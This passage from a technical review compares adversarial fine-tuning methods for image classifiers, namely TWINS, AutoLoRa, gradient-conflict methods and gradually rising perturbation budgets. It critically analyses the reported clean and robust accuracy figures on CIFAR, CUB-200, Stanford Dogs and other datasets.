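1. PGD attacks a batch of 128 images, using the gradients of the Adaptive Net.
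2. The trainer splits the attacked images into two halves of 64.
3. The Adaptive Net classifies the first half. It normalizes with that half's own means and variances, and updates its running statistics.
4. The Frozen Net classifies the second half. It normalizes with the stored pretraining statistics, which do not change.
5. The trainer adds the two losses and updates the shared weights once.

The loss for one batch is

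$$\sum_{i\in A} L\big(f_a(x'_i),\,y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i\in F} L\big(f_f(x'_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where A and F are the two halves, $f_a$ and $f_f$ are the Adaptive and Frozen Nets, and $x'_i$ is an attacked image. The strength λ sets how much the Frozen Net counts.

Only the Adaptive Net classifies images at test time, so the finished model is an ordinary ResNet-50 with downstream statistics. The pretraining statistics affect it only through the weights they helped to train. Unlike mixture batch normalization, TWINS doesn't require the user to choose a set of statistics for each image. But it doesn't correct the mismatch that mixture batch normalization addresses, because the Adaptive Net uses running statistics from attacked images to normalize clean images as well.

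Liu and colleagues call the extra memory and training time negligible. Splitting the batch keeps the number of processed images the same, and the attack, which is the compute-intensive step, uses only the Adaptive Net. The Frozen Net therefore trains on images designed to fool the Adaptive Net. These images may be somewhat easier for the Frozen Net to classify, but that should matter little because it is never attacked after training.

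Liu and colleagues tuned TWINS over five learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and six values of λ, so a full search takes 120 runs, compared with 20 for plain adversarial fine-tuning. They also appear to have chosen the settings on the same images they used to report accuracy. If so, the larger search gives TWINS a small advantage.

Accuracy changes little over a wide range of λ. On CIFAR-10, values from 0.1 to 3 gave clean accuracy between 90.46% and 91.56% and AutoAttack accuracy between 48.51% and 49.8%. At λ = 10, both fell to 10%, the rate for random guessing. This is consistent with training on fixed statistics being difficult, but such a large λ also makes every update much larger, which alone might cause the collapse.

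### An example with one channel

Suppose that a channel had mean 0 and variance 1 on the pretraining images, and has mean 0.5 and variance 4 on the downstream images. The two networks normalize an activation of 2 differently:

$$\text{Frozen: } \frac{2-0}{\sqrt{1}} = 2.0 \qquad\qquad \text{Adaptive: } \frac{2-0.5}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.75$$

The same feature of the same image now reaches the next layer at two different strengths. If the next layer responds only to values above 1, it responds in the Frozen Net but not in the Adaptive Net. The shared weights must produce the right label in both cases.

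Training can achieve this in several ways. Later layers can learn to tolerate the difference in scale, or rely more on channels where the two sets of statistics nearly agree. The weights that feed the channel can also change so that its downstream statistics move closer to the pretraining ones. Halving those weights would give the channel a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 1 on the downstream images. The original activation of 2 would become 1, which normalizes to

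$$\text{Frozen: } \frac{1-0}{\sqrt{1}} = 1.0 \qquad\qquad \text{Adaptive: } \frac{1-0.25}{\sqrt{1}} = 0.75$$

Batch normalization cancels the scaling, so the Adaptive Net's output hasn't changed, but the Frozen Net's output is now much closer to the Adaptive Net's. The Frozen Net's loss therefore penalizes weight changes that alter the typical size of each channel's signals, even though these changes would have little effect on the Adaptive Net's loss.

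Keeping the pretraining statistics is a looser anchor than L2-SP. It affects the distribution of a channel's outputs over many images, and many different sets of weights give the same mean and variance. The weights can therefore move far from the checkpoint while the fine-tuned network's statistics still match the pretrained network's.

The strength of the anchor also depends on whether the networks share affine parameters. If each network had its own, the Adaptive Net could learn a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.5 for this channel. It would then turn 0.75 into 2 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.0, matching the Frozen Net without the shared weights needing to adapt. Sharing the affine parameters prevents the Adaptive Net from matching the Frozen Net this way.

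Liu and colleagues are ambiguous on this point. They write that the networks share everything except the batch normalization layers, but their pseudocode has a single set of parameters. Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) compare TWINS with their own method in *AutoLoRa*, and describe a version of TWINS in which only the statistics differ. That version also applies the adjustable strength to the Adaptive Net's loss instead of the Frozen Net's.

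### The gradient explanation

Liu and colleagues give two reasons why TWINS works. The first is that the pretraining statistics contain information about robustness. The second concerns the size of the gradients and would apply even if the statistics contained nothing useful.

Write the weights that feed a channel as $w = \|w\|\,u$, where u has length 1 and gives their direction. In the Adaptive Net, only the direction affects the output, and the gradient satisfies

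$$\|\nabla_w L_a\| = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\|\nabla_u L_a\|$$

Shrinking the weights therefore enlarges the gradient without making the loss easier to reduce. Weight decay shrinks the weights throughout training, which enlarges the noise in the gradient along with the useful part. In the Frozen Net, the layer divides by a fixed standard deviation, so shrinking the weights doesn't have this effect. According to Liu and colleagues, the Frozen Net's gradient can grow only if training finds a direction in which the loss is steeper.

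Liu and colleagues' measurements partly support this. TWINS produced substantially larger gradients than plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256. Relative to their average size, the gradients varied about as much on CIFAR-10 and less on the other two datasets. Liu and colleagues argue that larger gradients help the network leave a poor starting point sooner, and that steadier ones reduce robust overfitting.

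The learning rate alone could explain why TWINS left the checkpoint faster on CIFAR-10, where the tuned value was 0.003 for TWINS and 0.001 for plain adversarial fine-tuning. The learning rates were equal on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, so the faster movement there is better evidence that TWINS itself causes it.

The loss may also have a different scale. In the pseudocode for combining TWINS with TRADES, the trainer averages the loss over each half of the batch and then adds the two averages. At λ = 1, the sum is roughly twice the average over the whole batch. If the basic version does the same in practice, some of the increase in gradient size comes from this doubling.

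TWINS clearly reduced robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD ended 2.9 points below its peak with plain adversarial fine-tuning, but only 0.5 points below it with TWINS. The peaks were almost equal, so stopping plain fine-tuning at its best epoch would have removed most of TWINS's advantage in robustness. Plain fine-tuning peaked slightly higher on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs, but TWINS peaked 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 points higher on CUB-200.

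### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and fine-tuned it for 60 epochs at 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy first, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. "Warm-up" means they updated the Frozen Net's statistics on attacked downstream images for one epoch before fixing them.

| Dataset | Plain | TWINS | TWINS with warm-up |
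|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.77 / 48.46 | 91.24 / 49.81 | 91.95 / 49.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.48 / 23.47 | 70.72 / 26.73 | 72.12 / 25.72 |
| Caltech-256 | 75.90 / 43.85 | 76.86 / 43.69 | 77.35 / 43.92 |
| CUB-200 | 65.74 / 22.82 | 68.09 / 22.33 | 67.64 / 23.58 |
| Stanford Dogs | 60.09 / 12.30 | 64.98 / 14.37 | 66.12 / 13.80 |

Without warm-up, TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21. Combining TWINS with TRADES gave smaller average gains over TRADES alone, 1.46 points in clean accuracy and 0.69 in robust accuracy. The combination lowered clean accuracy by 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and robust accuracy by 1.62 points on Caltech-256.

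These figures come from the more robust of two runs. Liu and colleagues also report averages over three runs, which are a better guide. In those results, the average gain in clean accuracy was larger, at 2.7 points, and clean accuracy rose on every dataset. The average gain in robust accuracy was smaller, at 0.5 points, with losses of 1.0 point on Caltech-256 and 1.4 on CUB-200. Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet, contributed a lot to both gains. On the other four datasets, TWINS gained on average 1.9 points of clean accuracy and only 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

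The large robust gain on CIFAR-100 also depends on using a weight decay of 0.0001, where plain adversarial fine-tuning did unusually badly. At 0.001, both methods reached 26.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, but TWINS had higher clean accuracy, at 70.74% compared with 67.92%. With checkpoints pretrained at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 instead of 4/255, TWINS improved on plain adversarial fine-tuning by 0.8 to 1.2 points in robust accuracy and 2.7 to 3.4 points in clean accuracy.

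TWINS therefore seems to improve clean accuracy fairly reliably, without consistently changing robustness. Liu and colleagues present it almost the other way around, since they designed it mainly to preserve robustness. The result is still good for someone trying to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

The benefit may also extend to images unlike those in ImageNet, although anchoring is riskier for such images. On a texture dataset, TWINS reached 57.39% clean accuracy and 21.54% robust accuracy, compared with 55.96% and 21.17% for plain adversarial fine-tuning.

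### Do the statistics have to come from the pretraining data?

To test whether the pretraining statistics matter, Liu and colleagues replaced them in the Frozen Net with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1. Clean and robust accuracy both fell compared with normal TWINS, and they concluded that the information in the statistics is essential. But the altered version still beat plain adversarial fine-tuning in clean or robust accuracy on some datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Stanford Dogs, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on that information.

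The test also changes two things at once, because setting the means to 0 and the standard deviations to 1 removes the information from pretraining and also creates a mismatch with the pretrained weights. For example, a channel whose real standard deviation is 0.1 would reach the next layer at a tenth of its usual strength. The Frozen Net would therefore perform very badly at first, and its loss would push the shared weights to compensate.

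Warm-up is a better comparison because it replaces the pretraining statistics with ones that do fit the weights. Even on CUB-200, the smallest of the five datasets, one epoch of warm-up leaves less than 1% of the original values. The "frozen" statistics then come from attacked downstream images passed through the pretrained weights.

Most of the benefit remained after warm-up, which would be unlikely if the pretraining data's statistics were essential. The average gain over plain adversarial fine-tuning rose from 2.18 to 2.84 points in clean accuracy and fell only from 1.21 to 1.03 points in robust accuracy. The Frozen Net apparently needs fixed statistics that suit the checkpoint's weights, and the images they come from matter much less. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiment with swapped statistics, in which matching the affine parameters mattered far more than the source of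 the images.

In the one-channel example, warm-up would set the Frozen Net's mean to 0.5 and its variance to 4. Both networks would then turn an activation of 2 into 0.75 at the start of training, and their outputs would differ only once weight updates had changed the channel's statistics. TWINS with warm-up therefore still anchors training to the checkpoint, but it does so by preserving the statistics that the pretrained weights produce on the new images.

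Walter and colleagues' results suggest why normalization statistics alone couldn't store much robustness. Re-estimating a standard network's statistics on attacked images gave it almost no robustness, and also training the output layer to suit the new statistics didn't help.

### Networks with layer normalization

TWINS has no direct counterpart in networks with layer normalization, because a Swin or ViT checkpoint stores no normalization statistics for a Frozen Net to keep.

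Liu and colleagues nevertheless suggest extending TWINS to layer normalization, because scaling the weights in front of such a layer also leaves its output unchanged. The gradient argument therefore still applies, but the Frozen Net would need fixed means and variances, which would have to be measured by running images through the checkpoint. If the warm-up results carry over, downstream images would be enough for this, without the original pretraining data.

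Fixed statistics would also change what the layer does, which is the harder problem. Suppose the signals from one image patch have a standard deviation of 1 and those from another have a standard deviation of 3. Layer normalization divides each patch's signals by their own standard deviation, so both reach the next layer at the same scale. Dividing both by a fixed value of 2 would leave one patch's signals three times as large as the other's. A ResNet with batch normalization already uses fixed statistics when it classifies a test image, but a pretrained transformer has never used them.

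## The case for changing the training instead of anchoring it

The case for L2-SP, freezing and TWINS depends on the idea that fine-tuning damages something useful in the checkpoint. In two other explanations, the problem is the training procedure. Clean and adversarial objectives may pull the shared weights in different directions, or the attacks may be too strong at the start, before the network has learned the new task. Both explanations apply to transformers as well as to networks with batch normalization.

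### Gradients that point in different directions

Write $g_c$ and $g_a$ for the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to the backbone's weights. A small step of size η that lowers the adversarial loss changes the clean loss by about

$$-\eta\,g_c^{\top}g_a = -\eta\,\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\cos(g_c,g_a)$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, each step that improves robustness raises the clean loss.

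Xu and colleagues averaged this cosine over all training images while fine-tuning robust checkpoints. Their baseline was a TRADES-style loss with no anchor. The clean gradient came from its cross-entropy term on clean images, and the adversarial gradient came from the KL term that makes clean and attacked predictions agree. On a dataset of textures, the average cosine stayed between roughly −0.55 and −0.30 for all 60 epochs, according to the conference version of their paper. TWINS had a somewhat higher cosine than the baseline and was also more robust.

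Opposed gradients cancel much of each update. If two gradients of length 1 have a cosine of −0.4, their sum has length 1.10, compared with 2 if they agreed. Xu and colleagues argue that this conflict makes training unstable, limits robustness and explains why both methods need careful tuning.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, add a theoretical reason to expect conflict. They measure it by

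$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

and prove that, for images of a given size, μ is at most proportional to the square of the perturbation budget. A short argument shows why. μ can never exceed half the squared length of $g_a-g_c$, and if the gradient varies smoothly with the image, a perturbation of size ε changes it by at most an amount proportional to ε. Halving the budget therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

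This is only an upper bound, so the conflict could be much smaller. Xue and colleagues studied it by training a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten ones from twos, a problem simple enough that the worst perturbation can be calculated exactly. As they raised the perturbation budget, the conflict grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, so this doesn't prove that the conflict lowered accuracy.

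### How AutoLoRa separates the objectives

AutoLoRa keeps the clean gradient out of the backbone. It adds a low-rank branch, built like a LoRA update, and sends clean images through the backbone and branch together. Attacked images go through the backbone alone. The loss for one image is

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\bar\theta+BA,\,\varphi}(x),y\big) + (1-\lambda_1)\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\theta,\varphi}(x'),y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta,\varphi}(x'),\,f_{\bar\theta+BA,\,\varphi}(x)\big)$$

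where θ stands for the backbone's weights, φ for the head's and BA for the branch's low-rank update. The bar over θ means that the clean pass treats the backbone's current weights as constants, so no gradient reaches them.

The first term trains the branch and head to classify clean images, and the second trains the backbone and head to classify attacked ones. The KL term pushes the backbone's predictions on attacked images towards the branch's predictions on clean ones, which indirectly gives the backbone some information about clean images. The separation isn't complete, because both classification terms train the head.

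Unlike ordinary LoRA, AutoLoRa updates the whole backbone. The low-rank branch starts at zero, so both paths initially compute the same function. At the default rank of 8, the branch adds less than 5% to the number of trainable weights.

After training, the user discards the branch. The finished model is an ordinary network made up of the backbone and the head, and takes no extra compute to run. Clean test images also go through the backbone without the branch, so the branch helps with them only through what the backbone and head learned from it during training.

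AutoLoRa also changes the order in which the network learns. If a is the branch's accuracy on clean training images in the current epoch, then

$$\lambda_1 = 1-a, \qquad \lambda_2 = 6a$$

On CIFAR-100, random guessing gives a = 0.01, so the clean term has a weight of 0.99, the attacked cross-entropy 0.01 and the KL term 0.06, and the backbone barely moves. When a reaches 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.8 and 4.8. Xu and colleagues describe this as solving the easier clean problem before the harder adversarial one. The schedule also resembles Hua and colleagues' method of training the head before the rest of the network.

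### Does the conflict cause the loss?

The negative cosines that Xu and colleagues measured don't show that plain adversarial fine-tuning moves against the clean objective. The KL term is lowest when the network gives the same prediction for every image, so it opposes learning to tell images apart. Plain adversarial fine-tuning instead uses the adversarial cross-entropy loss, which equals the clean loss plus the extra loss that the attack adds. If the gradients of these two parts have equal length and a cosine of −0.4, the gradient of their sum has a cosine of +0.55 with the clean gradient, so a step that lowers the adversarial loss would still lower the clean loss.

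Some opposition is also inevitable late in training. At a minimum of $L_{\text{clean}}+\beta L_{\text{adv}}$, the total gradient is zero, so $g_c=-\beta g_a$. The two gradients, averaged over the training set, then point in exactly opposite directions (unless both are zero), however accurate the network is. Xu and colleagues averaged the cosines of individual images, which don't have to reach −1, but the same tendency probably affects them.

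AutoLoRa's success doesn't settle the question either, because it combines the branch with changing loss weights. Xu and colleagues tested the weights by raising *a* to different powers. Increasing the power from 0.2 to 3 gives clean images more weight for longer. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy from 60.89% to 64.80% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 32.68% to 31.08%. Changing the weights alone can therefore shift clean accuracy on that dataset by about as much as the full method gains over its baseline. With ResNet-18, AutoLoRa also had slightly lower clean accuracy than TWINS on all six datasets, although TWINS doesn't separate the objectives.

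Xue and colleagues tried to reduce the conflict directly. At each step, their method adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial gradient to bring the update within a fixed angle of the clean gradient, about 37° in their main experiments. If the adversarial gradient is already within that angle, the method uses the clean gradient alone. When the two gradients have equal length, the clean gradient's weight is 0.65 if the cosine between them is 0.5, and 1.62 if it is −0.4.

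With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59%. The robustness results are hard to believe, because accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.42% at 8/255 to 70.33% at 32/255. An attack that gains so little from four times the budget is probably failing to find the network's weaknesses. AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD lowered accuracy to 63.01% and 44.55% at the same two budgets. On CIFAR-100, where Xue and colleagues also used AutoAttack, the improvement was smaller.

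Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) provide better evidence about the cause in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They trained networks from scratch to classify clean images and their attacked versions while keeping the features of each pair similar. They then measured the cosine between the gradients of the classification loss and the feature-matching loss.

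Matching features can pull the attacked image's features towards the clean ones, or the clean features towards the attacked ones. Waseda and colleagues suspected that the second pull damages good clean features, so they blocked it by treating the clean features as constants (a stop-gradient). Separately, they tried using separate batch normalization for clean and attacked images during training, and only the batch normalization for attacked images at test time. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (both in percent), and the cosine.

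| Network and dataset | Neither change | Stop-gradient | Separate normalization | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.93 / 46.50 / 0.06 | 82.47 / 45.21 / 0.68 | 84.35 / 47.96 / 0.14 | 85.51 / 49.30 / 0.59 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.25 / 41.17 / 0.03 | 86.60 / 42.04 / 0.31 | 87.13 / 47.31 / 0.01 | 88.27 / 47.98 / 0.23 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.23 / 19.66 / 0.00 | 61.55 / 20.15 / 0.58 | 62.41 / 22.45 / −0.03 | 67.04 / 22.25 / 0.40 |
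| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.70 / 20.72 / −0.01 | 61.82 / 19.76 / 0.38 | 62.72 / 24.32 / 0.00 | 67.87 / 24.46 / 0.22 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the stop-gradient removed most of the gradient conflict, but clean and robust accuracy both fell slightly. Separate normalization improved both accuracies in every row, although the gradients stayed close to perpendicular. The cosine between the gradients therefore predicts accuracy poorly.

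The conflict is probably one cause of lost clean accuracy, but removing it does little while another problem limits accuracy. Once normalization was separate, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy in all four cases, by 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.6 and 5.2 points on CIFAR-100. Some of this gain could come from weaker feature matching, since the stop-gradient removes half of its pull.

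### Strong attacks delay learning

Ngnawé and colleagues found a simpler problem. In adversarial fine-tuning from standard checkpoints, the network could go many epochs learning almost nothing about the new task, whereas in fine-tuning on clean images, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. They counted learning as starting in the epoch when clean validation accuracy passed 5%. With attacks of size 4/255, this happened around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on the car images and after epoch 30 on the aircraft images, out of 50 epochs.

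Larger budgets caused longer delays, and longer delays correlated strongly with lower final accuracy (absolute correlation above 0.9). A late start leaves less time to learn and wastes the epochs with the highest learning rates. The learning rate followed a cosine curve, so by epoch 30 it had probably fallen to less than half its peak.

With Swin on the car images, the adversarial loss hardly fell during the first 20 epochs, and the clean loss was almost equal to it. A network that gives nearly the same prediction for every image would behave like this, because an attacker can't change its predictions much. Such a network resembles the classifier in Zhang and colleagues' toy case that labels every input "positive". At this stage, the network has neither clean accuracy nor useful robustness, so it isn't trading one for the other.

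The abstract of *LORE* reports a related problem in visual encoders such as CLIP's, where instability early in adversarial fine-tuning leads to poor convergence and lower clean performance.

### Raising the budget gradually

Ngnawé and colleagues' solution is to start with clean images and increase the perturbation budget during training. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the full budget, the budget in epoch t is

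$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25}\,\varepsilon_g & 12\le t<37\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & 37\le t\le 50\end{cases}$$

With a full budget of 4/255, for example, the attack at epoch 20 is limited to 1.28/255. The two turning points come from earlier runs, in which Swin took 11 epochs of clean fine-tuning to reach 90% of its final validation accuracy on the aircraft images, and the average delay under full-strength attacks lasted until about epoch 37.

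The table gives clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy at 4/255 under the self-adjusting version of PGD, in percent.

| Checkpoint and dataset | Full budget throughout | Gradual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, Aircraft | 8.40 / 2.90 | 53.10 / 11.10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 67.47 / 40.02 | 76.55 / 34.74 |
| Standard Swin, Aircraft | 7.70 / 4.80 | 73.80 / 32.00 |
| CLIP ViT, Caltech-256 | 31.91 / 15.49 | 74.83 / 46.64 |
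| Robust ResNet-50, Aircraft | 63.10 / 41.80 | 66.50 / 36.20 |
| Robust Swin, Aircraft | 74.00 / 56.50 | 77.20 / 49.90 |

Across six standard checkpoints and five datasets, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations. It raised robust accuracy in 21 of them at 4/255 and in 27 at 8/255. (Ngnawé and colleagues count 28, but their tables give 27.) They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused those settings for the schedule, so the tuning did not favour the schedule. AutoAttack gave similar results on the four Swin runs they checked.

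These gains are very large for a change that adds no loss term and doesn't restrict the weights. In the last 13 epochs, the loss is exactly that of plain adversarial fine-tuning, so minimizing it doesn't require such low clean accuracy. With Swin on the car images, the scheduled run had about the same adversarial loss as the fixed-budget run at epoch 37, but a much lower clean loss.

CLIP's low accuracy with a fixed budget must come mostly from training the backbone and a random head on strong attacks from the start. Replacing CLIP's text-based classifier with a random head seemed a likely cause, but the scheduled run also starts with a random head, and its clean accuracy is 43 points higher.

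The schedule does much less to make up for a checkpoint's lack of robustness. On Aircraft, the standard Swin with a schedule nearly matches the clean accuracy of the robust Swin trained at the full budget, but its robust accuracy is 24.5 points lower. With robust checkpoints, the schedule improves clean accuracy but often reduces robustness. The robust ResNet-50, for example, gained 3.4 points of clean accuracy on Aircraft and lost 5.6 points of robust accuracy. Twelve epochs on clean images probably erase some of the checkpoint's robustness, as clean fine-tuning did in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments.

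### Why the increase has to be gradual

Ngnawé and colleagues tried other schedules with Swin on the car images at 4/255:

| Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget throughout | 60.20 | 31.90 |
| Sudden switch to full budget at epoch 5 | 64.20 | 29.50 |
| Sudden switch at epoch 12 | 1.90 | 1.40 |
| Steady rise from epoch 0 to 50 | 82.30 | 40.30 |
| Rise from epoch 5 to 25 | 81.10 | 48.60 |
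| Rise from epoch 12 to 37 (default) | 84.70 | 43.20 |
| Rise from epoch 25 to 50 | 84.30 | 24.80 |

Learning the task on clean images first is not enough. When training switched abruptly to the full attack at epoch 12, accuracy collapsed and never recovered. Raising the attack strength steadily from the first epoch, with no purely clean phase, provided most of the gain in clean accuracy. The size of the jump therefore matters more than having a separate clean phase. The default schedule also isn't the most robust one. Raising the attack strength from epoch 5 to 25 instead increased robustness by 5.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

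Weaker attacks on average don't fully explain the gain. Over 50 epochs, the default schedule averages half the full budget. Ngnawé and colleagues also tried drawing each epoch's budget at random between zero and the full value, which gives the same average. On Aircraft, Swin reached 30.10% clean and 7.90% robust accuracy with random budgets, compared with 73.80% and 32.00% with the schedule. With random budgets, strong attacks can come early, and the network only sometimes trains at the full budget near the end.

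Gradient conflict may partly explain why raising the budget gradually works. At zero budget, the clean and adversarial losses are identical, so their gradients are too. By Xue and colleagues' bound, the conflict can grow only slowly as the budget begins to rise. The network could then adapt to each small increase before the objectives diverge much. Ngnawé and colleagues saw signs of conflict when fine-tuning on clean images lowered the clean loss but raised the adversarial loss. They leave open whether the delay is the only cause of poor transfer.

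### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure that combines clean and robust accuracy. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the full one:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

They estimate it by attacking the network at each multiple of 1/255 and joining the results with straight lines.

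The measure is higher for networks that start with high clean accuracy and lose it slowly as the attack gets stronger, so it can rise even if robust accuracy at the full budget falls. For standard ResNet-50 on Caltech-256, the schedule lowered robust accuracy by 5.3 points but raised expected robustness from 53.74% to 55.67%. Averaging clean and robust accuracy gives almost the same figures, 53.7% and 55.6%, because when accuracy falls nearly in a straight line between zero and the full budget, a point of clean accuracy counts about as much as a point of robust accuracy.

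That may suit an application where most images are unaltered and some have small perturbations. It is less suitable against a determined attacker, who has no reason to use less than the full budget. Expected robustness rose in all 30 combinations of standard checkpoint and dataset at both budgets, but not always with robust checkpoints. For example, it fell from 78.69% to 77.99% with a robust ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) on the car images at 4/255.

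### Combining these methods with an anchor

Both AutoLoRa and a perturbation schedule could be combined with an anchor. AutoLoRa leaves the backbone's weights trainable, so a trainer could add an L2-SP penalty to its loss. The schedule changes only the strength of the attack and would work with a distance penalty, frozen layers or TWINS.

Xu and colleagues come closest to comparing a schedule with an anchor. They test AutoLoRa, which gradually shifts its loss weights from clean to attacked images, against TWINS, which keeps the pretraining statistics. In their CIFAR-100 tests at 8/255 from a standard ResNet-18 checkpoint, TRADES-style fine-tuning reached 30.62% clean accuracy and 13.33% accuracy under PGD. TWINS reached 57.16% and 26.24%, and AutoLoRa reached 56.36% and 27.21%. An anchor can therefore improve fine-tuning from a standard checkpoint about as much as AutoLoRa can, even though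 Liu and colleagues designed TWINS for robust checkpoints.

However, the baseline may have been unusually weak. Xu and colleagues took its learning rate from earlier experiments with robust checkpoints, and on CIFAR-100 it was a tenth of the rate used for TWINS. On the texture dataset, where the baseline had the higher learning rate, TWINS improved clean accuracy by only 1.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.5.

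Other studies combine an anchor with a different change to the training. Xue and colleagues applied their gradient method to a robust Swin checkpoint, using adapters so that most of the pretrained weights stayed frozen. On CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, this gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than a fixed weighting of the two losses. The improvement was smaller with ViT. Apparently, the two losses still conflict when most of the weights are frozen.

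*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2023) starts from a network trained on clean images and fine-tunes it adversarially, using the clean network as an anchor to keep the features similar. Waseda and colleagues quote its results for a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 as 73.05% clean accuracy and 24.32% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training reached 59.83% and 23.94% in their own runs, so the method gains a lot of clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. However, its anchor has already learned the same task, which a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet has not.

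None of these experiments combines a gradually rising perturbation budget with an anchor to pretrained weights or normalization statistics. The combination would be most useful to test on robust checkpoints, because an anchor might preserve their robustness during the early epochs, when training images are clean or only weakly attacked.

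## How much clean accuracy the anchors keep and what they cost in robustness

Two research groups have fine-tuned robust checkpoints with TWINS, and both measured higher average clean accuracy than with plain adversarial fine-tuning. The effect on robustness is less clear because the differences are small and the groups chose their final networks differently.

### Is the clean gain paid for in robustness?

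Xu and colleagues ran the larger comparison, on six datasets with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Both models were adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, then fine-tuned for 60 epochs at 8/255. "Plain" in the table means fine-tuning with the TRADES loss and no anchor, and the TWINS runs use the same loss. DTD is a dataset of textures. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

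| Network and dataset | Plain | TWINS | AutoLoRa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.51 / 47.52 | 85.27 / 47.89 | 84.20 / 48.95 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.55 / 24.07 | 63.03 / 25.45 | 62.10 / 27.48 |
| ResNet-18, DTD | 47.86 / 20.37 | 49.07 / 20.87 | 48.72 / 21.91 |
| ResNet-18, Stanford Dogs | 47.23 / 8.14 | 48.73 / 9.35 | 48.57 / 10.75 |
| ResNet-18, CUB-200 | 47.88 / 15.66 | 51.62 / 15.95 | 51.00 / 16.62 |
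| ResNet-18, Caltech-256 | 61.85 / 38.17 | 65.22 / 38.23 | 64.16 / 39.00 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 86.33 / 51.67 | 86.50 / 51.73 | 86.93 / 52.00 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 63.25 / 28.26 | 65.52 / 28.37 | 66.20 / 29.50 |
| ResNet-50, DTD | 52.99 / 23.35 | 54.22 / 23.88 | 53.35 / 25.59 |
| ResNet-50, Stanford Dogs | 62.68 / 12.73 | 63.64 / 14.41 | 62.33 / 17.44 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 57.27 / 23.09 | 63.58 / 23.71 | 62.78 / 24.40 |
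| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 66.78 / 42.17 | 69.41 / 42.27 | 69.85 / 42.63 |

TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.0 points with ResNet-18 and 2.3 points with ResNet-50. It also raised robustness, measured as accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.6 and 0.5 points respectively. Neither clean accuracy nor robustness fell in any of the benchmark's 12 rows.

The gains in robustness are too small to be meaningful, though, and TWINS seems to have left robustness roughly unchanged. On DTD with ResNet-50, the gain of 0.53 points amounts to about ten of the 1,880 test images, and on Caltech-256 with ResNet-18, the gain of 0.06 points amounts to about two of 3,549.

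The gain in clean accuracy from TWINS varies widely across datasets and networks. With ResNet-50, it was 6.3 points on CUB-200 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and it averaged only 1.5 points over the five datasets other than CUB-200. With ResNet-18, the gain on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points.

AutoLoRa was more robust than both other methods in every row, and it beat TWINS under AutoAttack by an average of 1.2 points with each network. Its clean accuracy was lower than that of TWINS in nine of the 12 rows, by 0.7 points on average with ResNet-18 and 0.2 with ResNet-50. With ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs, its clean accuracy was 0.35 points below that of plain fine-tuning, although Xu and colleagues report this difference as a gain of 0.15.

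The effect on robustness is less consistent in the repeated runs by Liu and colleagues, which used cross-entropy instead of TRADES. Based on their averages and standard deviations, the gain in clean accuracy is at least 3.7 times its standard error on every dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Under AutoAttack, only two of the five differences are more than twice their standard error. These are a loss of 1.4 points for TWINS on CUB-200 and a gain of 2.1 on Stanford Dogs. TWINS can therefore reduce robustness, but it doesn't do so consistently.

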